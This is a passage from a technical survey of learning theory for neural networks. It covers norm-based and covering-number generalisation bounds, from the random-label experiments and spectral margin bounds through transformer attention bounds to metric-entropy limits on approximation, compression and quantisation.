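Kohler and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulated data with one input, using four layers of 2,000 neurons and r = 8. With 100 examples and the higher of two noise levels, its median squared error over 50 data sets was 0.0086. Fully connected networks with three and five hidden layers had medians of 0.0136 and 0.0146, and a smoothing spline, a standard method, had 0.0076. With 400 examples, all four medians were between 0.0033 and 0.0039. The experiment shows that the algorithm is usable, but it does not test the theorem,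 because the networks were far too narrow and the target function had a jump.

A second theorem replaces d in the exponent with a smaller dimension d* when the inputs lie near a d*-dimensional surface. The permitted distance from the surface shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/(2s+d*)), so input noise of a fixed size violates the assumption once n is large enough. Neither theorem covers compositions, the structure for which least squares over deep networks has its clearest proven advantage.

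## 2017 to 2026: covers measured by the size of the weights, up to transformers

The regression theorems reach optimal rates by limiting the network's size according to the number of examples. By the mid-2010s, engineers were training image classifiers that had dozens of weights for every training image but still made few errors on new images. Bartlett had argued in 1998 that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. An experiment with deliberately meaningless data revived this idea by ruling out explanations based on the number of weights.

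### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the dataset's ten categories. These labels are unrelated to the images, so no classifier can have an expected error rate below 90 percent on new images. They trained standard networks on the random labels with the same settings as for the true ones. They did the same with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The following error rates, in percent, are for training without explicit regularisation.

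| Network and data | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 40.2 | 4.8 | 99.9 |

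The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. They took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. They could also fit images of pure noise.

For the small Inception network, the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. The number of weights is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. The VC dimension cannot explain it either, because a bound based on it holds for every distribution, including the one with random labels, and so can never be below 90 points for this network. The Rademacher complexity depends on the training images but not on their labels, so it is also the same in both runs. It is close to 1 here because the networks can match almost any random signs, so its bound on the gap is useless.

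Even a small network can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n + d weights are enough for n distinct inputs with d coordinates:

1. Choose a direction along which all inputs have different positions, and sort them by position.
2. Give each input its own ReLU neuron, which switches on just before that input and after all earlier ones.
3. Set the output weights from left to right. Each new neuron affects only its own input and later ones, so its weight can correct the output there without disturbing the earlier values.

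For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the experiment had.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment contradicts the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class. If that were so, the gap between the training error and the error on new images would be small for random labels too. With random labels the error on new images is bound to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it is almost zero.

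Explicit regularisation does not resolve the problem either. With random image crops and weight decay, the small Inception network's error on true labels fell only from 14 to 11 percent. On ImageNet, Inception V3 trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, still fitted 91 percent of the random labels.

The two runs do end with different weights, however, and a bound can use this difference if we sort networks by some norm of their weights. Each network then gets the bound for the class of networks with a norm no larger than its own. The norm has to suit the problem, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a kernel method on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The smallest-norm solution that fitted the training data had a norm of about 220 and an error rate of 1.2 percent. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 but lowered the error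 rate to 0.6 percent.

### Covering a whole layer at once

The norm that attracted most attention comes from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). A classifier for several categories outputs one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

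Bartlett and colleagues fix a margin γ > 0 and use a loss that is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at γ, and stays 0 above it. The average loss is at least the error rate. On the training data, it is at most the fraction of examples with a margin below γ. Changing the list of scores by some distance changes the loss by at most 2/γ times that distance, so a cover of the networks' scores gives a cover of the losses. This approach avoids a factor of the square root of the number of categories that appeared in earlier proofs, which treated each category's score separately.

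The next step is to cover a single layer. Suppose it has d inputs and m neurons, and let ρ be the root-mean-square length of the input vectors in the training data. Let b be the sum, over all neurons, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors, known as the (2,1) norm. We measure the distance between two such layers by the root-mean-square distance between their output vectors on the training data. Then

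ln N(ε) ≤ (bρ/ε)²·ln(2dm),

with (bρ/ε)² rounded up to a whole number. The proof applies Maurey's sampling argument to the entire layer.

1. Write the layer's outputs on all n examples as a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. This table is a weighted sum of simple pieces. Each piece feeds one input into one neuron and leaves all other columns at zero, so it is a matrix of rank one.
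2. Rescale every piece to size 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute weights in the sum then add up to at most bρ.
3. By Maurey's argument, some average of k randomly drawn pieces, with the right signs and scale, is within bρ/√k of the true table.
4. Choose k = (bρ/ε)², rounded up. Each draw picks one of 2dm signed pieces, so there are at most (2dm)^k possible averages.

The number of neurons appears only inside the logarithm. For ρ = 1, b = 10 and ε = 0.1, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons takes at most 143,000 bits. With 10,000 neurons and the same b, it takes at most 209,000 bits, although the layer now has a million weights.

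### Spectral complexity

To cover a whole network, Bartlett and colleagues cover the first layer's outputs, then cover the second layer's outputs separately for each member of the first cover, and so on. The sizes of the covers multiply, so the metric entropies add up. Each layer can amplify an earlier error by at most its spectral norm aᵢ, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. An error εᵢ in layer i therefore contributes at most εᵢ·a_{i+1}·…·a_L to the output error. Likewise, the inputs to layer i have a root-mean-square length of at most ρ·a₁·…·a_{i−1}.

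It remains to divide the permitted error ε among the layers. If layer i receives a share αᵢ, its metric entropy is proportional to (bᵢ/aᵢ)²/αᵢ². The total is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/aᵢ)^(2/3), which gives, apart from rounding up,

ln N(ε) ≤ (ρS/ε)²·ln(2W²), where S = a₁·a₂·…·a_L · ( Σ (bᵢ/aᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

S is the spectral complexity of the network. The bᵢ may measure distance from fixed reference matrices instead of from zero. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is a sensible reference.

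The metric entropy grows like 1/ε², the borderline case for chaining, so a factor ln n remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, plus

72·ρ·S·ln(2W)·ln(n) / (γ√n)

and two smaller terms, 8/n and 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). This version assumes limits on the norms that are fixed in advance. To cover all norms at once, Bartlett and colleagues use a further union bound, which doubles the constant to 144 and adds some logarithmic terms.

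The ratio S/γ doesn't change if we multiply all the weights in one layer by ten, since this multiplies both the scores and S by ten. This is an improvement over plain weight norms, which change even though the predictions stay the same.

The bound's main term can be far larger than 1, the highest possible error rate. An example is a network with 100 inputs and five layers of 100 neurons, whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and scaled so that every spectral norm is 1. Each neuron's incoming weight vector then has a length of about 0.5, so each bᵢ is about 50 and S is about 560. For inputs of length 1, a generous margin of γ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the main term is about 10,000. Bringing it below 1 would take about 45 trillion examples.

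At ε = 0.1 the sampling cover takes about 450 million bits, while the cover that rounds every weight of a network of this size takes two million. For dense matrices like these, b is about half the width times the spectral norm, so b² is proportional to the number of weights, the quantity the norm was meant to replace. The sampling cover is small only when the network has a few strong neurons and many weak ones, or stays close to its reference matrices.

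Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most P is at least a constant times ρP/√n. The proof uses the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), which lets a deep network compute any linear function by passing ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) unchanged through its layers. Linear functions alone have a complexity of this order. Any upper bound for this class must therefore grow at least in proportion to P, but the result does not show whether the second factor in S, which is 560 in the example, is necessary.

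### Spectral complexity on real data

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, without normalisation or regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap, and was much larger for random labels than for true ones. But it kept growing late in training, after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

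They then compared whole distributions of margins. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after they divided each margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels.

- The normalised margins on MNIST, an easy task, were far larger than those on CIFAR-10.
- With random labels, MNIST was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.
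- CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of photographs into 100 categories, looked as hard with its true labels as CIFAR-10 with random ones. The network's test error on it was indeed large.
- Random images were harder still than random labels.
- Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

Unlike the number of weights, the measure differs between good and bad runs of the same network. But the experiments compare only relative sizes. Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the curves to make them comparable, and left out the constants and logarithms when normalising the margins. Any quantity that grows when a task is hard to fit could produce the same agreement, so the experiments do not show that the covering argument is what limits the gap.

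### Path norms, convolutions and noise

In the same year, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound using a different method, PAC-Bayes. Bartlett and colleagues showed that this bound is never better than their own, apart from logarithmic factors. Other researchers used different norms or types of network.

A path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the results, so it depends on whether large weights are connected to each other. Suppose one input feeds two neurons with weights 100 and 0.01, and the output gives these neurons weights 0.01 and 100. The product of the spectral norms is about 10,000, but the path norm is 2. Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro studied such norms in 2015, but their bounds contained a factor that grew exponentially with depth. In 2018 Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir reduced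 this factor to √L for products of layer norms, and removed the explicit dependence on depth and width under further conditions. In 2023 Antoine Gonon and colleagues extended path norms to networks with pooling and skip connections, which pass values directly to later layers. For residual networks trained on ImageNet, the resulting bounds were still far above 1.

Convolutional networks need their own bounds because they apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, but on a 32 × 32 image it corresponds to 1,024 neurons, so its length is added 1,024 times in the (2,1) norm. In 2019 Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi proved a bound that depends on the number of filter weights and how far they move from their initial values, but not on the size of the image. In 2021 Antoine Ledent and colleagues proved norm-based bounds in which each filter contributes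 only once.

Alireza Fathollah Pour and Hassan Ashtiani found in 2022 that a little random noise can replace the limits on the weights. Suppose each layer adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to its outputs. If rounding moves a layer's outputs by much less than τ, the noisy outputs have almost the same distribution as before, and no later layer can make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The errors of the layers therefore add up instead of multiplying. This requires a finer grid, which adds about log₂(1/τ) bits per weight.

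In their experiment with sigmoid networks on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to improve on earlier uniform bounds. Noise this small is far too weak to affect any prediction, so the improvement reflects the looseness of the earlier bounds more than any benefit of noise. A year later they showed that noise can reduce the number of examples needed to learn with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. For sequences of length T and w unbounded weights, learning can require on the order of w·T examples without noise, but only w·log(T/τ) with it.

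### Attention needs a cover for every position

Transformers, the networks used in current language models, also take sequences as input, but they process all positions at once. The input is a list of T vectors x₁, …, x_T, called tokens, with d coordinates each. An attention head computes the output for one token x as follows.

1. It gives every token xₜ the score xₜ·Qx, where Q is a d × d matrix of weights (the product of the "query" and "key" matrices).
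2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. Each is proportional to the exponential of the score.
3. The head averages all tokens with these weights, and further matrices and an activation function transform the average.

The number of weights does not depend on T, but a rounding error in Q changes all T scores. The absolute changes in the attention weights sum to at most twice the largest change in any score, so a cover must keep the error small at every token. The layer cover of Bartlett and colleagues controls only the root-mean-square error. With 1,000 tokens, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows an error of 3.2 in a single score, which would multiply that token's weight relative to the others by about 24. Making the cover √T times finer would prevent this, but it would also multiply the cover's metric entropy by T.

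Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, instead use a cover in the largest gap over all tokens of all examples. For matrices with (2,1) norm at most b and tokens of length at most ρ, it satisfies, up to constants and further logarithms,

ln N(ε) ≤ (bρ/ε)²·ln(dnT).

A union bound makes the logarithm plausible. When we approximate a matrix by random sampling, the probability of a large error at any one token falls exponentially with the number of draws. Increasing the number of draws in proportion to ln(nT) is therefore enough to keep the error small at all nT tokens.

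For a single head with bounded norms, the bound on the generalisation gap is then of order √(ln(dnT)/n). With a million examples and ignoring d, increasing T from a thousand to a million raises the bound by only 15 percent. For several layers, the bound also contains a product of spectral norms raised to a power of order L.

Edelman and colleagues conclude that attention favours sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the T positions. They tested this with a synthetic task in which the label is the logical AND of a few bits at unknown positions in a long sequence. The number of examples that transformers needed grew roughly like log T. No method could do much better, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. There are about 166 million ways to choose three positions out of 1,000, so identifying the right three takes at least 28 examples. For a million positions, it takes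 at least 58.

### Removing the sequence length

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove the sequence length T from the bound on the cover's size. If the absolute values of each token's coordinates add up to at most ρ, then every token is a weighted average of the 2d corner points that have a single nonzero coordinate, equal to ρ or −ρ. Two matrices whose outputs are within ε of each other at the corners are therefore within ε at every token, however many tokens there are. By symmetry, one corner from each opposite pair is enough, so d points replace all nT tokens and ln(dnT) becomes a logarithm of the matrix dimensions.

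They give three versions of the cover for a matrix with d columns and k rows. In each, β is the limit on the weights.

| Limit ρ on each token | Limit β on the matrix | Metric entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute coordinates | Largest sum of absolute weights in any column | d·(βρ/ε)²·ln(2k + 1) |
| Sum of absolute coordinates | Sum of the lengths of the columns | (βρ/ε)²·ln(dk), up to constants and logarithms |
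| Length | Sum of all absolute weights | (βρ/ε)²·ln(2dk + 1) |

The last version samples individual entries of the matrix, without using the corners, until the approximation is within ε/ρ of the matrix in the Euclidean distance between their lists of weights. The error is then at most ε for every token of length ρ.

These covers require stricter limits on the tokens or the weights. In a 512 × 512 matrix whose entries all have the same size, the sum of all absolute weights is about 23 times the sum of the column lengths. Using the last version instead of Edelman and colleagues' cover therefore multiplies the factor (βρ/ε)² by 512, but for a million sequences of 1,000 tokens it reduces the logarithm only from 27 to 13. Ignoring hidden constants, the bound without T is much larger for a dense matrix at any realistic sequence length, but it can be smaller if most entries are close to zero.

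For a single layer, Trauger and Tewari need to cover only Q. The other matrices enter the bound only as factors, as the norm does in the bound for the variation space. With H attention heads, the bound grows in proportion to H. The method for several layers gives a bound that grows faster, as H^1.5.

They tested the result on a task in which the label is the majority vote of nine bits at fixed positions in a sequence of 20 to 200 bits. For each length they trained a one-layer transformer five times on 300 examples. Neither the largest generalisation gap nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed any trend with length. This fits a bound without T and Edelman and colleagues' bound equally well, since √ln(nT) grows by only 12 percent over this range.

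Long sequences can still be harder to learn from than short ones. The counting argument for the AND task shows that finding a few relevant positions takes more examples as T grows. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is for fixed norms, because the norms must grow with T. For example, if all other tokens have a score of 0, a token gets half of a head's attention only if its score is ln(T − 1), which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. With tokens of bounded length, the weights in Q must therefore grow with log T.

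### Bounds that use the rank

In practice, Q is usually the product of two narrow matrices, so its rank r is much smaller than d. For example, a 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but one of rank 64 can be written as the product of two matrices with 65,536 entries in total. In *On Rank-Dependent Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024), Lan Truong proved rank-dependent bounds on the size of covers for linear maps and applied them to one-layer transformers. The resulting bound on generalisation error does not depend on T and shrinks like 1/√n, without the factor ln n in earlier results.

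For ordinary deep networks, Ledent, Rodrigo Alves and Yunwen Lei connected rank and norms in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025). They add up the p-th powers of each weight matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. When p is close to zero, this sum is close to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. Larger values of p give a more conventional norm. Suppose a network has L layers of width W, with weight matrices of rank r. With p near zero, the number of examples needed is of order W·r·L², up to logarithms, while the number of weights is of order W²·L. For W = 1,000, L = 10 and r = 10, these expressions equal one million and ten million.

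The bounds for transformers compare as follows.

| Bound | Sequence length T | Depth L | Norms | Rank of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | logarithmic | product of norms to a power of order L | spectral and (2,1) norms | not used |
| Trauger and Tewari, one layer | none | one layer only | sums of absolute weights, or (2,1) norm with a stricter limit on tokens | not used |
| Trauger and Tewari, several layers | none | product of norms to a power of order L | the same, plus spectral norms | not used |
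| Truong | none | one layer only | limits on tokens and weights | logarithmic |

### The product of layer norms

Except for the results on noisy networks, the norm-based bounds for several layers all contain a product with one factor per layer or, in a path norm, one factor per step of each path. The product comes from assuming that every later layer amplifies an error as much as it can. The metric entropy of a norm-based cover has the square of this product as a factor, whereas covers that round each weight have such a product only inside a logarithm.

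For transformers, the factors are above 1 even when the weights are modest. In Trauger and Tewari's theorem, a layer whose matrices all have spectral norm 1 can amplify an error by a factor of 5. Of this 5, 1 comes from the tokens that the head averages and 4 from changes in the attention weights. An error in the first of twelve layers can therefore grow by 5¹¹, or 49 million, which multiplies the metric entropy by about 2 × 10¹⁵. The factors are this large even though the theorem assumes that the network rescales every token to length at most 1 between layers.

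Actual signals grow far less than this. A large square matrix with independent, normally distributed weights stretches a typical vector by only half its spectral norm, and ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. Each layer therefore stretches a typical input 2√2 times less than the worst case. The product of spectral norms overstates the size of the signal by a factor of about 33,000 after ten layers and about 4 × 10²² after fifty. Training changes the weights, so these figures are not exact for a trained network. But margins are differences between actual scores, and when they are this much smaller than the product, the ratio S/γ grows exponentially with depth.

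## 2019 to 2026: what covers prove that networks cannot do

An upper bound on the size of a function class's cover limits both how badly its functions can overfit and what they can approximate. If a class of networks has a small cover and a class of target functions needs a large one, some targets must be far from every network. These limits hold for every training method because they apply even to the best network in the class.

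### Comparing two classes

Let F be a class of networks and G a class of targets, and suppose that every function in G lies within ε of some function in F. Ou and Bölcskei show that F then needs a cover at least as large as that of G at a scale four times coarser:

N_F(ε) ≥ N_G(4ε).

The proof starts with a smallest ε-cover of F. Every target lies within ε of some network, which lies within ε of a member of the cover, so every target lies within 2ε of a member. The inequalities M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε) then imply that the cover has at least as many members as the largest 4ε-packing of G, which has at least N_G(4ε) members.

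The factor 4 allows for definitions that require the members of a cover to belong to the class. If the members may lie outside the class, as when step functions cover Lipschitz functions, the ε-cover of F is already a 2ε-cover of G, so N_F(ε) ≥ N_G(2ε).

The argument is even shorter for networks stored in a computer, because F is finite and serves as its own cover. A fixed arrangement of p weights with 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32p) functions. Lipschitz functions of ten inputs need at least 1,048,576 bits at accuracy 0.1, so a network needs at least 32,768 weights to approximate all of them, whatever its activation function or wiring. For twenty inputs, it needs at least 34 billion.

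Siegel and Xu use the same kind of argument for shallow ReLU networks. A network of n neurons with bounded weights can be described with about n·log n bits, so its error on the variation class cannot fall with a better exponent than n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). The same holds if one bounds each output weight separately instead of bounding their sum.

### A network as a code

In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues treat a network as a code for the function it approximates. The length in bits of the shortest code that keeps the error below ε for a whole class is the metric entropy of the class, rounded up. If this length grows like ε^(−1/γ), γ is the optimal exponent of the class. For smoothness classes, γ is s/d.

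To write down a network with p nonzero connections, they record the following in order.

1. The number of connections, the number of layers and the number of neurons in each layer.
2. For each neuron, the index numbers of the neurons that it feeds. Each index takes about log₂ p bits.
3. The biases and weights, with a multiple of log(1/ε) bits for each.

The total is at most a constant times p·log(p)·log(1/ε) bits. Bölcskei and colleagues' count for a network with about a thousand connections and 20 bits per weight is at most 108,000 bits, including 61,000 for the weights and biases. Since no code for the class can be shorter than its metric entropy, the error over the class cannot fall faster than p^(−γ), apart from logarithmic factors. The ReLU networks that approximate smooth functions by multiplying use about ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε) weights, which is close to this limit. Bölcskei and colleagues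 also prove that networks reach the optimal exponent for every class that wavelets, or a broad family of related systems, represent optimally.

The third step works only if rounding the weights changes the function by at most ε. Bölcskei and colleagues prove that a multiple of log(1/ε) bits is enough for this if the depth is fixed, the activation function is Lipschitz, and the weights grow no faster than some power of p.

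Some limit on the weights is essential. In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus constructed a smooth, increasing activation function with which a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function on the cube to within any error ε > 0. For ten inputs, the network has two hidden layers of 30 and 63 neurons and at most 2,253 connections. Only the weights change as ε shrinks, and Bölcskei and colleagues show that no fixed power of 1/ε bounds them. Even without a network, a countable list of functions that comes arbitrarily close to every target can approximate any one of them with a single term, but there is no limit on how many bits it may take to write down that term's position.

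### Matching bounds for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks whose weights are at most B ≥ 1 in absolute value, Ou and Bölcskei determine the metric entropy up to constants. For every ε below one half it lies between two constants times

W²L·log₂( (W+1)^L·B^L / ε ).

The first factor is roughly the number of weights, and the second is the number of bits per weight. The upper bound comes from rounding every weight and holds for all W and L. The lower bound is new. It comes from a packing of piecewise linear functions and assumes that W and L are at least 60. Both bounds hold for the largest gap, the mean-square gap with uniformly distributed inputs, and the average absolute gap.

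1. A network with d inputs can ignore all but the first, so a packing of functions of one input is enough. Functions that are far apart in the average absolute difference are also far apart in the other two distances.
2. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal pieces. Let a function start at 0, take any of about E/(4εN) equally spaced heights up to E at the end of each piece, and run straight in between. On the first piece where two such functions differ, the area between them is a triangle, and its size is more than ε. The class therefore has a metric entropy of at least about N·log₂(E/(4εN)) bits.
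3. For whole numbers u and v, a network of width 20u and depth 30v can compute every such function with u²v breakpoints. The number of pieces is thus proportional to the number of weights. However, if the weights are at most 1, the construction only works for extremely small heights E.
4. Add another 30v layers to amplify the output. Each of them can add up 10u copies of the signal with weight B, which multiplies the height by 10u·B. The largest height E therefore grows exponentially with depth, and log₂(E/ε) is of order L·log(WB) + log(1/ε). Multiplying this by the number of pieces gives the lower bound.

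The constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. For W = L = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the construction has 24 pieces and heights up to about 10³², which gives a lower bound of about 2,400 bits, while rounding every weight takes 684 million bits. The theorem therefore shows how the entropy grows, but for a network of a given size it does not rule out a much smaller cover than rounding gives.

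If only p of the weights may be nonzero, and p is not too small, then p replaces W²L in both bounds, which then match up to a logarithmic factor.

### Compressing and quantising networks

Engineers often replace a network with a smaller one. Suppose every network of width W and depth L can be replaced this way with an error of at most ε < 1/8. Comparing covers then shows that the smaller networks must have at least as many bits as the original ones, up to constants. If the replacement is exact, this bound holds for every such ε, and as ε shrinks, the log(1/ε) terms dominate both sides and cancel. Exact compression of the whole class can therefore reduce the number of weights by at most a constant factor, however large the new weights are.

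Approximate compression is less restricted. If we take W = 100, B = 1 and a moderate ε, and ignore constants, halving the width at the same depth removes three quarters of the weights, so each remaining weight must carry four times as many bits. This requires weights of up to about two million. Ou and Bölcskei point out that larger weights can make up for a smaller network only if they grow exponentially, but their inequality also allows extra depth to compensate. A network half as wide and twice as deep has half as many weights but about the same total number of bits.

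Quantisation keeps the size of the network and restricts each weight to a finite set of values. With b bits per weight, there are at most 2^(5W²L·b) networks. Comparing covers shows that the worst-case error is at least

(W+1)^L·B^L·2^(−cb)

for some constant c, or 1/8 if that is smaller. To keep the error below ε, the number of bits per weight must therefore grow at least in proportion to L·log(WB) + log(1/ε). An evenly spaced grid already achieves this growth, so a cleverer choice of values can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

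Ou and Bölcskei also work out the metric entropy of the quantised networks. When the accuracy ε is coarse, the entropy is of the same order as for networks with unrestricted weights. Below a certain ε, it stops growing and stays at a constant fraction of the bits needed to store the network. Symmetries such as reordering the neurons therefore waste at most a constant fraction of those bits.

All these limits concern the worst network in the class. A trained network may be far less sensitive to rounding than the functions in the packing, so the limits do not conflict with the common practice of storing each trained weight in eight bits or fewer.

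### The limit for Lipschitz functions

The bounds settle how well ReLU networks with weights of at most 1 can approximate the functions on an interval that are Lipschitz with constant 1 and take values between −1 and 1. Let κ be the error for the worst of these functions. Their metric entropy at accuracy 4κ is of order 1/κ, so up to constants

W²L·( L·log(W+1) + log(1/κ) ) ≥ 1/κ.

The second term in the brackets does not matter, and κ is at least of order 1/(W²L²·log W). Ou and Bölcskei had already constructed networks with an error of this order, so this lower bound is sharp.

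Before this result, the best lower bound came from the VC dimension. About 1/(2κ) tents, each slightly higher than κ, fit next to each other on the interval, and each can be given a plus or minus sign. A network within κ of the resulting function has the same sign as that function at the top of every tent, so the networks shatter these points and their VC dimension is at least about 1/(2κ). Since the VC dimension of ReLU networks is at most of order W²L²·log(WL), κ is at least of order 1/(W²L²·log(WL)).

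For networks of constant width, this bound is weaker by a factor of log L. It also applies only to the largest gap, because it uses values at single points, while the covering argument also works for average errors. But it allows weights of any size, and networks with unrestricted weights have no finite cover when distance is measured by the largest gap.

Ou and Bölcskei then combine the two methods. Cutting off the outputs at −1 and 1 cannot increase the error, since the targets stay in that range. The resulting networks have finite fat-shattering dimension, so they have a finite cover in mean-square distance even when their weights are unbounded. In this distance, unbounded weights can reduce the error by at most a factor of order log²(WL)/log W. Large weights therefore help ReLU networks very little, unlike networks with the activation function of Maiorov and Pinkus.

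### Why very deep networks do better than expected

At constant width, the number of weights p is proportional to the depth, so the error for Lipschitz functions of one input falls as p^(−2). Networks of fixed depth with weights of moderate size cannot do better than p^(−1), up to logarithmic factors. Dmitry Yarotsky found this effect in 2018 for functions of d inputs, where very deep networks reach p^(−2/d) instead of p^(−1/d).

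The networks satisfy the entropy limit and do not meet only the assumption that each weight carries about log(1/ε) bits. As in the regression result for Lipschitz functions, each weight carries on the order of L bits, because later layers can amplify a tiny change in an early weight. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of one in a million takes about a thousand weights with a thousand bits each, whereas a shallower network would use about a million weights with a few bits each.

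This advantage disappears on a computer with fixed precision. If each weight has 32 bits, p weights carry at most 32p bits. Approximating Lipschitz functions with f(0) = 0 to within ε requires 1/ε − 1 bits, so the error cannot fall below about 1/(32p), whatever the network's depth.

For other classes, it is not known whether the faster rate is possible. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* proves that networks with p nonzero weights and depth L have a worst-case error of at least order (p·L·log(pB))^(−1/2 − s/d) on the spectral Barron class. Networks whose depth grows like log²(p) attain this bound up to logarithmic factors. At constant width, the bound would allow an exponent twice as large, but no one has constructed networks that achieve it.

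### Stable widths and Lipschitz widths

A general way to study these effects is to describe an approximation method as two maps. An encoder turns the target function into n numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into an approximation. For a neural network, the encoder is the choice of weights and the decoder is the network.

In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli required both the encoder and the decoder to be continuous. For smoothness classes, this rules out the faster rates. One can place n + 1 smooth bumps of height h in separate cells and multiply each by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one of these numbers equal to 1 or −1. These functions form the surface of an (n+1)-dimensional cube. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous encoder must map some function f on this surface and its negative −f to the same n numbers. The decoder then returns the same approximation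 for both, although they are 2h apart, so the error is at least h, which is of order n^(−s/d). The weights of very deep networks that beat this rate must therefore depend discontinuously on the target function, so two almost identical targets can get very different weights.

For other classes, continuity is too weak a condition. The counterexample to the converse of Carl's inequality used orthonormal functions, with the k-th divided by log₂(k + 1). If we connect each of these scaled functions to zero by a straight segment, describing a function on the segments to accuracy 1/m takes on the order of m bits. But two real numbers can describe every such function exactly. We draw the segments as spokes in the plane, each in its own direction, with length 1/k for the k-th, and use the coordinates of the point that represents the function. The maps from functions to coordinates and back are both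 continuous, but some spokes lie so close together that a tiny error in the coordinates can lead to a completely different function.

Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, exclude such methods by requiring both maps to be Lipschitz with a fixed constant. The stable manifold width is the smallest worst-case error such maps can achieve. They prove a version of Carl's inequality for these widths: if the widths shrink like n^(−r), the entropy numbers must shrink at least as fast. When error is measured by the mean-square gap, they also prove a converse: a stable method with 26n parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 2 can achieve an error of at most three times the n-th entropy number. The proof projects the 2ⁿ members of a cover into 26n dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them, then extends the maps to all other points. For other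 ways of measuring error, their bound contains an extra factor that grows like a power of n.

Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021), in *Lipschitz widths*, drop the condition on the encoder and require only that the decoder be Lipschitz with constant γ on a unit ball of parameters. A γ of about twice the radius of the class is enough for n parameters to do at least as well as n bits. To construct such a decoder, we assign each of the 2ⁿ members of a cover to a corner of an n-dimensional cube. As the parameters approach a corner, the decoder's output moves in a straight line from a central function to the member assigned to that corner.

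How much better the parameters can do depends on γ. *Limitations on approximation by deep and shallow neural networks* (2022) gives a simple count for γ = 2^φ. If the Lipschitz width is below ε/2, cover the ball of parameters at accuracy ε/(2γ), which takes at most (6γ/ε)ⁿ points. The decoder turns these points into an ε-cover of the class, so

n·( φ + log₂(6/ε) ) bits, rounded up,

are enough to describe every function in the class to accuracy ε.

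For networks of fixed depth and bounded weights, γ grows like a power of n, so φ is of order log n and the usual entropy limit holds up to a logarithm. For networks of constant width, γ can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Then φ is of order n, and the total is about n² bits. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk prove that if the entropy numbers of a class shrink like n^(−α), the Lipschitz widths with exponentially growing γ shrink like n^(−2α), so the best possible exponent exactly doubles. For Lipschitz functions of d inputs, α is 1/d, which gives Yarotsky's rate of n^(−2/d).

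These widths measure what the best encoder could achieve, but that encoder may be impossible to compute. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) points out that even a stable encoder may have to solve an NP-hard optimisation problem, and finding the best weights of a neural network is one of the difficult cases.

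## 2017 to 2026: why covers say little about trained networks, and attempts to repair them

Covers give sharp limits on what networks of a given size can approximate, but they have done much less to explain why a particular network, trained on a particular dataset, makes few errors on new data. Most of the bounds they give for real networks are far above 1, the highest possible error rate. Many also rise when the true generalisation gap falls, and in some examples no uniform bound of the usual kind can be informative.

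### Bounds above 100 percent

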